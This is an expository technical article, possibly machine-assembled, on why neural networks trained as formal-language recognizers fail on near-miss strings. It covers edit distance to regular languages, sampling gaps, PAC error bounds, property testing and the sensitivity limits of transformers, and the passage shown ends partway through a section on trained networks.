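# Near-miss strings: why sequence classifiers fail on inputs a few edits from a language

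## Strings, languages, recognizers and edit distance

A formal language is a set of strings, and a recognizer is any device that reads a string and accepts it if it belongs to that set or rejects it if it doesn't. Researchers train neural networks as recognizers to find out which patterns a network can learn from labelled examples. A trained network can do well on strings drawn at random and still fail on strings one or two symbols away from a member of the language.

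The language made up of 01 repeated any number of times includes the string 0101010101. A network might correctly reject 1101000110, which looks nothing like a member, but accept 0101000101, which differs from a member in a single symbol. Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) measured a weakness of this kind in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*. They trained networks on 10,000 strings of at most 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. The best of 40 transformers (a network design described below) classified 86 per cent of the test strings correctly, while the best networks of two older designs classified them all correctly. For 50 strings outside the language, they then compared the transformer's loss, which measures how wrong its output was, with the number of edits separating each string from the language. The loss was highest near one and two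 edits. Fifty strings is a small sample, and the transformer's loss on this language also rises with length, so closeness to the language probably doesn't fully explain the errors. A shortage of training examples close to the language doesn't explain the result either, because the training data was already weighted heavily towards strings with few edits.

### Languages and the machines that recognize them

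An alphabet is a finite, non-empty set of symbols, such as {0, 1}. A string is a finite sequence of symbols from the alphabet, and the empty string, written $\varepsilon$, has none. A formal language over an alphabet is any set of strings, finite or infinite. For example, the language $(01)^*$ is $\{\varepsilon, 01, 0101, 010101, \ldots\}$, where the star means "zero or more copies". A string in the target language is a positive example, and any other string is a negative example. A string's label is its correct classification as positive or negative.

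A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, is a machine with finitely many states. It begins in a fixed start state, moves to a next state on each symbol it reads, and accepts if it finishes in one of the states marked as accepting. A language is regular if some DFA recognizes it. For $(01)^*$ two states are enough. State A is both the start state and the accepting state. From A the symbol 0 leads to B, from B the symbol 1 leads back to A, and there are no other moves, so the machine rejects any string that calls for a missing one. On 0110 it goes from A to B and back to A, finds no move from A on the symbol 1, and rejects. (Many textbooks add a "dead" state, which catches all such strings and has no way out. The language is the same.)

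Four network designs come up repeatedly in this literature:

- A simple recurrent neural network (RNN) reads one symbol at a time and computes a new vector of numbers, its hidden state, from that symbol and the previous vector.
- A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is an RNN with a separate memory cell and learned gates that control what enters the cell, what stays and what leaves.
- A gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a lighter relative of the LSTM, with fewer gates and no separate cell.
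- A transformer carries no running state from symbol to symbol. At each position it computes weighted averages of the vectors at other positions, an operation known as attention, and it stacks several layers of this.

To turn one of these networks into a recognizer, Butoi and colleagues apply a learned linear function to the vector at the last position and convert the result into a probability. The network accepts a string if the probability is at least one half. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network until its answers fit the labelled examples. Nothing in this procedure guarantees that the network will correctly classify strings outside the training data.

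### Distance to a language

The edit distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-symbol insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other. It can be much smaller than the number of positions at which the strings differ. For example, 1010 and 0101 differ at all four positions, but two edits turn the first into the second, deleting the leading 1 and appending a 1.

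The distance from a string $w$ to a language $L$ is the edit distance to the nearest member:

$$d(w, L) = \min_{u \in L} d(w, u)$$

For some languages this distance has no upper limit. *Asymptotic Hausdorff and Language Similarity* (Fisman and Meirom, 2026) discusses the string of $n$ copies of $a$, which needs about $n/2$ edits to reach the closest word of $(ab)^*$ because every second letter has to change. By contrast, the string 10101 is one deletion away from $(01)^*$, and extending the alternation by a thousand symbols would not change that distance.

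Because $L$ is usually infinite, we cannot find the edit distance from $w$ to $L$ by comparing $w$ with every member. For regular languages, an exact method exists. Allauzen and Mohri (2009), in *Linear-Space Computation of the Edit-Distance between a String and a Finite Automaton*, credit the first version to Wagner and show that several later algorithms all amount to a search for the shortest path through a graph. Butoi and colleagues use such a search to measure how far their negative examples are from the language.

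Each node of the graph is a pair $(i, q)$. The number $i$ says how many symbols of $w$ the process has dealt with so far, and $q$ is the DFA state after reading the edited string written so far. The path starts at position 0 in the start state. From $(i, q)$ there are four kinds of move:

- **Match, cost 0.** Copy the next symbol of $w$ and follow the DFA's move on that symbol. This leads to position $i+1$ and a new state.
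- **Replacement, cost 1.** Write a different symbol in its place and follow the DFA's move on the symbol written. The position again goes up by one.
- **Deletion, cost 1.** Skip the next symbol of $w$. The position goes up by one and the DFA state stays as it was.
- **Insertion, cost 1.** Write an extra symbol and follow the DFA's move on it. The position stays where it was.

A path that ends at the last position in an accepting state determines a member $u$ of the language and one way of editing $w$ into $u$. The path's total weight is the number of edits. Conversely, every way of editing $w$ into a member of the language corresponds to such a path, so the minimum total weight of these paths is $d(w, L)$.

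Here is the calculation for $w = 01101$ against $(01)^*$, using the two-state DFA above. Each entry is the smallest number of edits on any path to that pair.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol just read | – | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| State A (accepting) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| State B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

At position 0, reaching A takes 0 edits, since the process starts there, and reaching B takes 1, the insertion of a 0. The first two symbols match the DFA's moves, so the path with the fewest edits goes to B and back to A with none. A has no move for the third symbol, a 1, so the path deletes it and stays in A, which takes 1 edit. The last two symbols match again, and the path ends in A with a total of 1 edit.

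Three paths tie at this number of edits. Two delete a 1, either the second symbol or the third, giving 0101. The other inserts a 0 between the two adjacent 1s, giving 010101. The table's row for state A also gives the distance of every prefix of the string from the language. For example, 0110 is two edits away.

No move goes backwards in $w$ or skips ahead by more than one symbol, so a program can work through the positions in order and hold only two columns in memory. Allauzen and Mohri show that the running time is proportional to the length of the string times the size of the DFA, with an extra factor logarithmic in the number of states for a general DFA. The same search computes the distance from a member to the nearest non-member once the dead state is added to the DFA and the accepting and non-accepting states are swapped.

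A near-miss is a string outside the language but a small distance from it, typically one or two edits. A border pair is a member and a non-member that are one edit apart. The term comes from *MLRegTest* (van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 1,800 regular languages with test sets for each, which describes such pairs as forming the border of a language. For example, 0101 and 01101 are a border pair for $(01)^*$. The string 0110 is also a near-miss, but it belongs to no border pair because the nearest members of the language are two edits away.

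### Four example languages

Four regular languages will serve as running examples.

| Language | Rule | A member | One edit away, outside | One edit away, still inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 | 01 repeated zero or more times | `010101` | `010001` | none |
| Parity | an odd number of 1s | `01011` | `01010` | `010110` |
| No aa | two a's never stand side by side | `babab` | `baaab` | `babbb` |
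| Dyck-(2,3) | balanced brackets of two types, nested at most three deep | `[()]` | `[())` | none |

The language $(01)^*$ is called Repeat 01 in FLaRe, the benchmark that Butoi and colleagues released. It has exactly one member of each even length and none of odd length, so any single edit to a member produces a non-member. An insertion or deletion makes the length odd, and a replacement produces a different string of the same length, which cannot also be in the language.

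For parity, flipping any symbol in a string changes its label. Inserting or deleting a 1 also changes the label, but inserting or deleting a 0 does not. Every non-member is therefore one edit from the language, however long it is. The parity language in FLaRe contains strings with an odd number of 1s, while the example in van der Poel and colleagues contains strings with an even number of a's, but the two are equally difficult.

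Van der Poel and colleagues draw a small automaton for the language of strings that contain aa. The language "no aa" is its complement. A recognizer can decide membership in "no aa" by sliding a two-symbol window along the string. Many edits do not change membership. The string bbbbb, for example, is not on the border, because one edit can add at most one a and a violation needs two.

Dyck languages are sets of balanced bracket strings. Without a depth limit they are not regular, because a DFA cannot track an unlimited number of open brackets. Dyck-(2,3) limits the depth to three, so a DFA only has to track which brackets are open and in what order, which gives 15 possibilities. As with Repeat 01, any single edit to a member takes it out of the language. The depth limit also makes some balanced strings near-misses. For example, `(((())))` nests four deep and is two edits from the language.

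Older experiments mostly use the seven Tomita grammars, small regular languages over {0, 1}, some of which are closely related to the languages above. Tomita grammar 2 is $(10)^*$, which is Repeat 01 with 0 and 1 swapped. Grammar 4 forbids 000. Grammar 5 requires an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* that little separates the members of grammar 5 from its non-members, since flipping any one digit of an even-length string changes whether it belongs to the language.

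### Two errors after a small edit

Suppose a network classifies a string $x$ correctly, and we then edit $x$ into $x'$. The edit is label-changing if it moves the string into or out of the language, and label-preserving otherwise. The network can misclassify $x'$ in either case.

After a label-changing edit, a recognizer errs by keeping its old answer, as when a recognizer for $(01)^*$ accepts 0101 and also accepts 01101. After a label-preserving edit, it errs by changing its answer, as when a recognizer for "no aa" accepts babab but rejects babbb. Both errors misclassify $x'$ and count equally in a plain accuracy score, but they need opposite corrections. A network that gives the same answer to every string makes the first error at every border pair and never makes the second. Training that holds a network's answers steady under small edits, without checking whether each edit changes the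 label, may remove errors of the second kind but add errors of the first.

A definition of robustness can leave out edits that change the correct label. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) defines a network $f$ as robust at a string $x$ if there is no $x'$ that has the same correct label as $x$, is no further from $x$ than the nearest string of the opposite class, and gets a lower score from $f$ for its correct label than for some other label. For a member of $(10)^*$, the nearest non-member is one edit away and no other member is that close, so the only string to check is the member itself. The network is therefore robust at that member if it classifies it correctly, even if it also accepts every near-miss around it.

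Telling the two errors apart requires knowing the correct label of the edited string, and outside formal languages that is often a matter of judgement. Wang and colleagues explain that work on images usually treats a human viewer as the authority but, because people can't check every altered image, uses the label of the original. This assumes that the edit preserved the label. For sentences or program code, it is even harder to specify which edits preserve the label. A regular language has a DFA that labels any string, edited or not, in a single pass, so both kinds of error can be counted. The experimenter also knows the rule that generated the data and can produce as many members, non-members and border pairs as needed, which is one reason van der Poel and colleagues give for using formal languages.

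Exact distances also matter in practice, when making near-misses. The obvious method is to apply a few random edits to a member, but the number of edits is only an upper limit on the result's distance from the language. For example, deleting the first two symbols of 0101 takes two edits and gives 01, which is also in the language. A membership test catches that case. It doesn't catch a string that is only one edit from some other member after three random edits, but the shortest-path calculation does.

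## What randomly drawn examples leave out

An experimenter who doesn't build near-misses on purpose gets only the ones a random sampler draws, which can be almost none or nearly all of them, depending on the language and the sampler. Repeat 01, "no aa" and parity are simple enough to count, so the counts for these languages are calculated from their definitions, not measured on networks.

### Repeat 01: about one near-miss in 50,000

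A sampler that draws uniformly from the 20-symbol strings over {0, 1} chooses among $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ strings, only one of which is in the language. A single edit keeps the length even only if it is a replacement, so exactly 20 strings are at distance one. Another 361 are at distance two, of which 190 differ from the member by two replacements and 171 by an insertion and a deletion.

A random sample of 50,000 non-members contains, on average, 0.95 strings one edit from the language and 18 within two edits. There is a 39 per cent chance that it contains no strings one edit away. The average non-member is about seven edits away.

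A badly wrong rule can pass a test on randomly drawn examples. Suppose a recognizer accepts any string of length 20 that agrees with 0101… in at least 18 positions. It wrongly accepts 210 of the 1,048,575 non-members, so its accuracy is 99.99 per cent on data with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. On border pairs of this length, its accuracy is 50 per cent because it accepts both strings in every pair.

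A sampler that picks the length first produces more near-misses, but few distinct ones. Suppose it picks a length from 1 to 20, each equally likely, and then a non-member of that length. About 14 per cent of the negatives are then one edit from the language, or roughly 7,100 in a sample of 50,000. But more than 99 per cent of those have ten symbols or fewer, and only 60 such strings exist, so the sample repeats them many times. Near-misses are still rare among longer strings, and quickly become rarer as length increases. At length 40, only 40 of about 1.1 trillion strings are one edit from the language.

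### No aa: the gap is on the other side

For "no aa" the result depends heavily on the size of the alphabet. Van der Poel and colleagues use alphabets of 4, 16 and 64 symbols in MLRegTest. With 64 symbols, a uniformly drawn string of length 25 contains aa only 0.6 per cent of the time. To get equal numbers of both classes, the sampler therefore has to draw its negatives directly from the complement, choosing each non-member of length 25 with equal probability. Because the letter a is rare, a string that contains aa usually contains it just once, and a single replacement removes it, so about 99.7 per cent of the negatives are one edit from the language.

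Here the sample lacks positives at the border. About 68 per cent of the members contain no a. Such a string is only two edits from a non-member, but it belongs to no border pair. It also can't show whether a recognizer has learned that the two a's must be adjacent.

The rule "reject if the string contains two or more a's" correctly rejects every non-member. It also wrongly rejects members with two or more a's that are all separated, such as a string with a's in the third and tenth positions. These make up 5.2 per cent of the positives, so the rule scores 97.4 per cent on random balanced data.

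On border pairs made by replacement, with every such pair at length 25 equally likely, the rule gets 71.5 per cent of the members and all of the non-members right, or about 86 per cent overall. The member in each pair must contain at least one a, since otherwise a single replacement couldn't create aa. Members with several a's appear in more pairs than members with one, because there are more places where a replacement creates aa.

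The score also depends on how the pairs are made. It falls to about 74 per cent when the pairs start from non-members of length 25 and repairs can be insertions or deletions. An insertion can break up aa by putting any of 63 letters between the two a's. The rule rejects the resulting member because it still contains both a's.

With an alphabet of just two letters, the same language at the same length is nearly the reverse.

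| "No aa" at length 25 | Alphabet of 2 | Alphabet of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Members among all strings | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| Members one edit from a non-member | all but one | 32% |
| Non-members one edit from a member | 3.9% | 99.7% |

With a two-letter alphabet, about half the symbols in a random string are a's, so the string contains aa in many places and needs about four edits on average to repair. Yet every member except the string of 25 b's is one edit from a non-member. A sampler that produces adequate negatives with a 64-letter alphabet therefore leaves out most near-misses when the alphabet has only two letters.

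### Parity: nothing is left out

Every flip changes the label, so every non-empty string belongs to a border pair. Random sampling therefore can't miss the border.

At any fixed length, every member of the parity language appears in the same number of border pairs made by replacement, and the same is true of the non-members. Any recognizer's expected accuracy on pairs drawn uniformly from this set therefore equals its expected accuracy on random balanced data of that length. If a network does badly on parity, the reason has to do with the function itself, whose value depends on every symbol, and not with how far the training or test strings were from the border.

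A network trained on random strings also almost never receives both a string and a one-symbol variant of it. Among 50,000 random strings of length 40, the chance that even one pair differs in exactly one position is under 5 per cent.

### Average edit distance for the Tomita grammars

To put a number on how far apart the two classes lie, Wang and colleagues defined an average edit distance in their comparison of rule-extraction methods. Let $P_N$ be the members of length $N$ of a grammar $G$ and $Q_N$ the non-members of that length. For each string, find the distance to the nearest string of the opposite class. Average these distances within each class, then take the mean of the two averages:

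$$D^N(G) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{|P_N|}\sum_{x \in P_N}\min_{y \in Q_N} d(x,y) \;+\; \frac{1}{|Q_N|}\sum_{y \in Q_N}\min_{x \in P_N} d(x,y)\right)$$

The average edit distance of the grammar is the limit as $N$ grows. For the seven Tomita grammars Wang and colleagues report these values at fixed lengths:

| Grammar | Members | N = 8 | N = 10 | N = 12 | N = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1* | 2.51 | 3.00 | 3.50 | 4.00 |
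| 2 | (10)* | 2.51 | 3.00 | 3.50 | 4.00 |
| 3 | an odd run of 1s is always followed by an even run of 0s | 1.13 | 1.18 | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| 4 | no 000 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.18 | 1.22 |
| 5 | even number of 0s and even number of 1s | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | number of 0s minus number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0\*1\*0\*1\* | 1.17 | 1.31 | 1.51 | 1.75 |

The first entry is the mean of two averages, one for members of 1* and one for non-members. At length 8 the only member is 11111111, and one flip takes it out of the language, so the members' average is 1. Each of the 255 non-members needs as many flips to enter the language as it has 0s. The 256 strings contain $8 \times 128 = 1024$ zeros, all in non-members, so the non-members' average is $1024/255 \approx 4.02$. The mean of 1 and 4.02 is 2.51.

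The entry for (10)* is the same, which is correct only if replacements are the only edits allowed. The distance from a non-member to 10101010 is then the number of wrong symbols, and the distances again add up to 1024. If insertions and deletions also count, 01010101 is only two edits from 10101010, even though all eight of its symbols are wrong. The 255 distances then add up to 796, and the value drops from 2.51 to 2.06. The comparison paper states the restriction to replacements in a footnote. The verification paper by Wang and colleagues includes insertions and deletions in its definition of edit distance but prints the same table, so anyone reusing these values should read them as replacement counts.

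Wang and colleagues use these values to sort the grammars into three classes: the average tends to infinity for grammars 1, 2 and 7, stays above 1 for grammars 3 and 4, and equals 1 for grammars 5 and 6. (Grammar 6 has two exceptions at some lengths. At length 10, for instance, the strings of all 0s and all 1s need two flips.) They treat grammars with smaller distances as more complex, and in their experiments these grammars were harder to learn robustly.

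The middle class differs from the first only in how fast the average distance grows. Replacing one 0 in each block of three within a run removes every 000 from a string. A long random binary string needs one such replacement per 14 symbols on average, and nearly all long strings are non-members of grammar 4. Grammar 4's average distance therefore also grows without limit, by about 1 for every 28 extra symbols, compared with 1 for every 4 in grammar 1. This growth is barely visible at lengths up to 14.

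The same paper also uses entropy to measure how common members are. If all $2^N$ strings of length $N$ are put in random order, $F$ is the number of pairs of adjacent strings with different labels. The grammar's entropy is the growth rate of the expected value of $F$, $\limsup_{N\to\infty} \frac{1}{N}\log_2 E[F]$. It is 0 if the number of members grows only polynomially with length, as for grammars 1, 2 and 7, and 1 if members keep a constant share of all strings, as for grammars 5 and 6. Entropy takes less computation than the average distance, but at length 8 it is between 0.85 and 0.88 for grammars 3, 4, 5 and 6, so it barely separates grammars that the average distance does distinguish.

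For sampling, the separate average distances for members and non-members matter more than the combined average, which can't show which class a random sample will represent badly. In grammar 1, the member is one flip from the border and the typical non-member is four flips away. For "no aa" over 64 letters, the members are further away than the non-members. Wang and colleagues drew their negative examples as random strings of 0s and 1s, checking that each was outside the language. For grammars 1 and 2, this procedure yields mostly distant negatives, except at very short lengths.

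### What a low error rate leaves open

Why does a high score on such data reveal so little about near-misses? The usual definition of error in learning theory, which Gaudel, Lassaigne and colleagues (2013), in *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing*, set out in their survey, is a probability under the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ from which the examples come:

$$\text{error}(h) = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[f(x) \neq h(x)]$$

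Here $f$ is the correct classification and $h$ is the learned one. In Valiant's model of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, an algorithm succeeds if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it produces an $h$ whose error is at most $\varepsilon$. Let $R$ be any set of strings with total probability $p$ under $\mathcal{D}$. A classifier that is wrong on every string in $R$ and right everywhere else has error exactly $p$, so it counts as a success if $p$ is below $\varepsilon$.

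For Repeat 01 at length 20, the strings at distance one make up about 0.002 per cent of the non-members. A tester who draws non-members uniformly needs about 157,000 of them for a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one near-miss. At length 40 the number is about 82 billion, so adding random test data is a very slow way to find errors on near-misses.

A learning guarantee doesn't remove the problem. Gaudel and colleagues describe how Angluin's algorithm learns a DFA exactly if it can ask whether any given string is in the language, and can also propose a DFA and receive a string that the DFA misclassifies. The learner can instead test each proposal on random samples, and regular languages are then PAC-learnable. But it stops once a large enough sample contains no disagreement, so a DFA that is wrong only on near-misses can pass that check.

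PAC guarantees hold for any distribution $\mathcal{D}$, but they bound the error only on examples drawn from the same $\mathcal{D}$ as the training examples. An experimenter who wants low error on near-misses therefore has to put near-misses into $\mathcal{D}$.

The argument shows that a network can score well on random strings and still fail near the border, but not that any particular network does. A network that has learned the exact rule also classifies near-misses correctly, as the error-free LSTMs and simple RNNs of Butoi and colleagues on Repeat 01 illustrate. Evidence of failure has to come from tests near the border. Van der Poel and colleagues ran such tests and found that networks generally did worse on them than on random strings. In software testing, Gaudel and colleagues similarly note that it is hard to estimate how many faults random test cases will detect without strong assumptions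 about what the faults are and how they are distributed.

### Rejecting distant strings after reading a few symbols

Low probability is one reason random negatives can make an easy test. Another is that strings far from a regular language are easy to reject, in a precise sense that comes from property testing. This branch of algorithm theory studies approximate decisions made from a small part of the input.

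The algorithm knows the length $n$ of a string and can query the symbol at any position. It must accept members, and reject with probability at least 2/3 any string that is $\varepsilon$-far from the language. A string is $\varepsilon$-far if turning it into a member by replacing symbols takes at least $\varepsilon n$ replacements. The algorithm may give any answer for a non-member that is closer than this.

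Repeat 01 is a simple example. The algorithm rejects if the length $n$ is odd. Otherwise, it queries 11 random positions and rejects if any symbol differs from the one at the same position in 0101…. It always accepts strings in the language. If at least a tenth of the symbols are wrong, all 11 queries miss them with probability at most $0.9^{11} \approx 0.31$, so the algorithm meets the requirement for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The number of queries doesn't depend on the string's length. But the algorithm accepts a string of 1,000 symbols with a single wrong one about 99 per cent of the time.

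Alon, Krivelevich and colleagues proved in *Regular Languages are Testable with a Constant Number of Queries* that this works for every regular language. Their algorithm needs $\tilde{O}(1/\varepsilon)$ queries, where the tilde hides powers of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The constants depend on the language but not on the length of the string.

The proof looks for infeasible runs. These are stretches of consecutive symbols that no member of the same length can contain at that place. Finding one proves that the string is not a member. In the basic case the DFA's useful states can all reach one another, and the argument goes as follows:

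1. Go through the string from left to right and cut off the shortest infeasible run each time, until none is left. Call the number of runs $h$.
2. Flip the last symbol of each run. Because the run was as short as possible, this makes it feasible.
3. Join the repaired runs into a member. This takes at most about $m$ further changes per run, where $m$ is a constant of the DFA that says how long a path must be before one is certain to exist between two given states (subject to a divisibility condition on the length).
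4. The string is then at most $hm + 2m + 2$ changes from the language. If it is $\varepsilon$-far, and long enough, $h$ must be at least $\varepsilon n/2m$.

A distant string therefore contains many separate infeasible runs, each of which proves that the string is not in the language. Most of these runs must be short, since there isn't room for many long ones, so a few randomly placed windows will probably contain one. The right window length isn't known in advance, so the algorithm tries several, which adds logarithmic factors. A near-miss may contain just one infeasible run, and a few windows will probably miss it.

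Bathie and Fijalkow (2025), in *The Trichotomy of Regular Property Testing*, settled how many queries are necessary. They consider algorithms that always accept members and choose all their positions before seeing any symbol. Every infinite regular language then falls into one of three classes:

- **Trivial:** no queries at all, for small enough $\varepsilon$ and long enough strings.
- **Easy:** a number of queries proportional to $1/\varepsilon$.
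- **Hard:** a number proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$.

A language's class depends on how many minimal patterns prove a string to be outside it. The language is trivial if there are none, easy if there are finitely many, and hard if there are infinitely many. (The exact statement treats lengths with different remainders separately.) The language $(ab)^*$, which is Repeat 01 in other letters, is easy. So is "no aa", because its only minimal pattern is aa itself. This classification requires the queried positions to be chosen in advance. Bathie and Fijalkow give a language that is hard under this restriction but needs only about $1/\varepsilon$ queries if each position can depend on earlier answers.

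Parity is trivial by this definition. Every non-empty string is at most one replacement from the language, so no long string is $\varepsilon$-far from it, and an algorithm that accepts everything without reading a symbol meets the requirement. But recognizing parity exactly requires reading every symbol.

### Bracket languages need more queries

For non-regular languages, such as balanced brackets without a depth limit, the number of queries can depend on the string's length $n$. Alon and colleagues found that a constant number is enough for one type of bracket but not for two. *Query Complexity of Testing Structured Parenthesis Languages* (Jackman, Palit and Raskhodnikova, 2026) makes both results much sharper. For one type, the number of queries is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, and choosing positions adaptively doesn't help. For two or more types, any algorithm needs at least on the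 order of $n^{2/5}$ queries, up from the previous lower bound of $n^{1/5}$, and the best known algorithm needs only slightly more. An algorithm that chooses all its positions in advance needs at least on the order of $n^{1/2}$.

With one type of bracket, a string is balanced if the number of open brackets never drops below zero and ends at zero, and an algorithm can estimate that number well from a sample of positions. With two types, the algorithm also has to check that a round bracket closes a round one. To do this, it has to query both brackets of a pair, and which two positions form a pair depends on everything between them.

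The lower-bound proof builds strings in which this matching is hard to find. It uses a simpler language, in which each string contains a plain copy of a bit sequence and a reversed copy with filler symbols scattered through it. To make the negative strings, the proof replaces the middle third of the plain copy with fresh random bits. An algorithm can detect the change only by querying two corresponding positions, and the filler hides which positions correspond. Jackman and colleagues place the filler so unevenly that guessing is nearly useless, and then transfer the bound to brackets.

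Dyck-(2,3) is regular, so the constant bound of Alon and colleagues still applies to it. The bounds for unlimited nesting are worst-case results about deliberately constructed strings, so they don't imply that randomly drawn unbalanced strings are hard to reject.

### Does this explain what networks do?

If a few symbols are enough to tell members from distant strings, then a network trained and tested on members and distant strings could score well with a shortcut that ignores most of the input, and it would fail on near-misses. This argument has several weak points, and the property-testing papers contain no experiments on networks.

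Random negatives are not always far from the language, where "far" means a distance proportional to the length. They are far for Repeat 01, since about half the symbols are wrong. For "no aa" over 64 letters at length 25, the typical negative is one replacement from the language, which is 4 per cent of its length. With $\varepsilon = 0.04$, on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ queries is on the order of the whole string, so a shortcut saves nothing. No string is far from the parity language. For brackets of one type, a random string of $n$ brackets usually needs only on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ replacements, a vanishing fraction of its length. Of the cases counted at the start, the argument fits Repeat 01 and "no aa" over two letters, where a long random string needs about one replacement for every six symbols.

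A string can be close to a language in edit distance but as far as possible from it in replacement distance, which counts only replacements. For Repeat 01, the string 1010…10 is two edits from the language but wrong in every position, and the sampling algorithm rejects it after one query. Bathie and Fijalkow note that an algorithm that works for replacement distance also works for edit distance, but their lower bounds don't carry over. The freedom to answer arbitrarily therefore applies more to near-misses made by replacement than to those made by insertion or deletion.

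Most importantly, property testing measures a query algorithm only by how many symbols it reads, but a network gains nothing by ignoring part of the string. An RNN reads every symbol in order, and a transformer has access to all positions at once. Someone who knows the language also designs the query algorithm, while a network has to learn its rule through training. The theorems show that a shortcut exists for strings far from a regular language, but whether training finds the shortcut or the exact rule depends on which functions a given network learns easily.

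## Why networks resist changing their answer on one symbol

Transformers have trouble with functions whose correct answer often changes when a single symbol changes. Proofs and experiments published since 2019 partly explain why. The explanation fits parity well, but applying it to Repeat 01 takes more care, because changing one symbol of a random string almost never changes the correct answer, while changing any symbol of a string in the language always does.

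### Sensitivity

The sensitivity of a function $f$ at a binary string $x$ is the number of positions at which flipping the symbol changes $f(x)$. Average sensitivity is the mean over all strings of a given length $n$. With $x^{\oplus i}$ for the string $x$ with its $i$-th symbol flipped:

$$s(x,f) = \#\{\,i : f(x^{\oplus i}) \neq f(x)\,\}, \qquad as_n(f) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x} s(x,f)$$

Minimum sensitivity is the smallest value of $s(x,f)$ over all strings $x$ of length $n$. When $f$ is membership in a language, $s(x,f)$ counts the border pairs that contain $x$ and are made by replacement, not by insertion or deletion.

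Two further languages are useful for comparison. First contains the strings that begin with 1, and majority contains the strings with more 1s than 0s. At length 20 the values are:

| Language | Minimum | Average | Maximum | Strings with sensitivity 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 0 | 3.5 | 11 | 695,860 |
| Repeat 01 | 0 | 0.00004 | 20 | 1,048,555 |

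For strings of length $n$, the average is $n$ for parity and 1 for First, and it grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ for majority. A function that assigns its labels by coin toss averages about $n/2$.

For Repeat 01, the only member of length 20 has sensitivity 20. Each of the 20 strings one flip away has sensitivity 1, since only one flip leads back to the member, and every other string has sensitivity 0. The average sensitivity over all $2^{20}$ strings is therefore $40/2^{20}$, or about 0.00004.

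### How far one symbol can move a transformer's output

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved two kinds of limit. One concerns hard attention, a simplified design in which each attention head reads only the position with the highest score. For any such transformer, and any fraction $C$ below 1, one can fix some symbols of a length-$n$ input so that at least $Cn$ positions remain free but the output depends on only a constant number of them. The proof goes layer by layer, fixing symbols that score high enough to keep the heads from reading nearly all the other positions. On a long enough input, some free symbol therefore has no effect on the output. Flipping that symbol changes the parity of the string (whether its number of 1s is even or odd), so a transformer meant to recognize parity must misclassify one of the two strings.

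This argument doesn't work if a few symbols can determine the answer. Hahn's example is 1*, the strings without a 0. One head attends to a 0 if there is one, and the network then rejects the string. The same method works for Repeat 01. A head can attend to a 1 in an odd position or a 0 in an even position, and the network can check separately that the length is even. High sensitivity at the member therefore doesn't prevent a hard-attention network from recognizing the language.

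Real transformers use soft attention, which spreads its weight over all positions. The weight on a position is proportional to the exponential of its score. If all scores lie between $-1$ and 1, no position can get more than $e^2/n$ of the weight, which is 18 per cent at length 40 and 1.5 per cent at length 500. As a result, in a transformer without layer normalization, flipping one symbol changes the output at any other position by at most $C/n$, where $C$ depends on the network's weights. Hahn and Rofin (2024) state this bound in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* and credit it to Hahn and to later work by Li and colleagues.

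The bound limits a network's confidence more than its accuracy. The two strings of a border pair get nearly equal scores, but a threshold between those scores still classifies both correctly. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) built transformers by hand that recognize parity and First exactly, and measured their loss on 1,000 random strings at each length. Without layer normalization, the loss quickly approached 1 bit per string as the strings got longer, the same loss as giving each answer a probability of one half.

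Layer normalization can magnify the difference of order $1/n$ that one flipped symbol makes in an input of length $n$. It subtracts each vector's mean and divides the result by $\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the vector's entries and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the entries are nearly equal, this division greatly increases the differences between them, including the one caused by the flipped symbol. The loss of Chiang and Cholak's transformers didn't depend on input length when $\varepsilon$ was zero. When $\varepsilon$ was positive, the loss grew with length, but more slowly than without normalization.

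Transformers can therefore compute parity in principle, but Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) proved in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that one layer is not enough. If the last symbol is held fixed, each head in a one-layer transformer computes a ratio of two linear functions of the input bits. The network's answer then reduces to conditions on polynomials of bounded degree, and a theorem of Kane limits the average sensitivity of functions defined by such polynomials to $\sqrt{n}$, up to logarithmic factors. Parity exceeds this limit because its average sensitivity is $n$. The limit is nearly tight, since one layer can compute majority, which has average sensitivity of order $\sqrt{n}$.

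Kozachinskiy and colleagues also constructed a four-layer transformer that computes parity with soft attention and no layer normalization. This is consistent with Hahn's bound because their definition accepts an answer if the correct symbol scores highest by any amount, and their position vectors grow with the position. But training may not find a solution that can be constructed on paper, and Chiang and Cholak could not find their own parity solution by training.

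### What random and trained networks compute

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, first estimated the sensitivity of untrained transformers and LSTMs with random weights. Most of their reported results are for strings of length 20, with 75 to 1,000 networks per configuration. When they drew the weights from a wide range, from $-10$ to 10, the transformers clustered at very low average sensitivity, and the LSTMs were much more sensitive. Under the initialization that practitioners normally use, both had low sensitivity, though the transformers' was somewhat lower.

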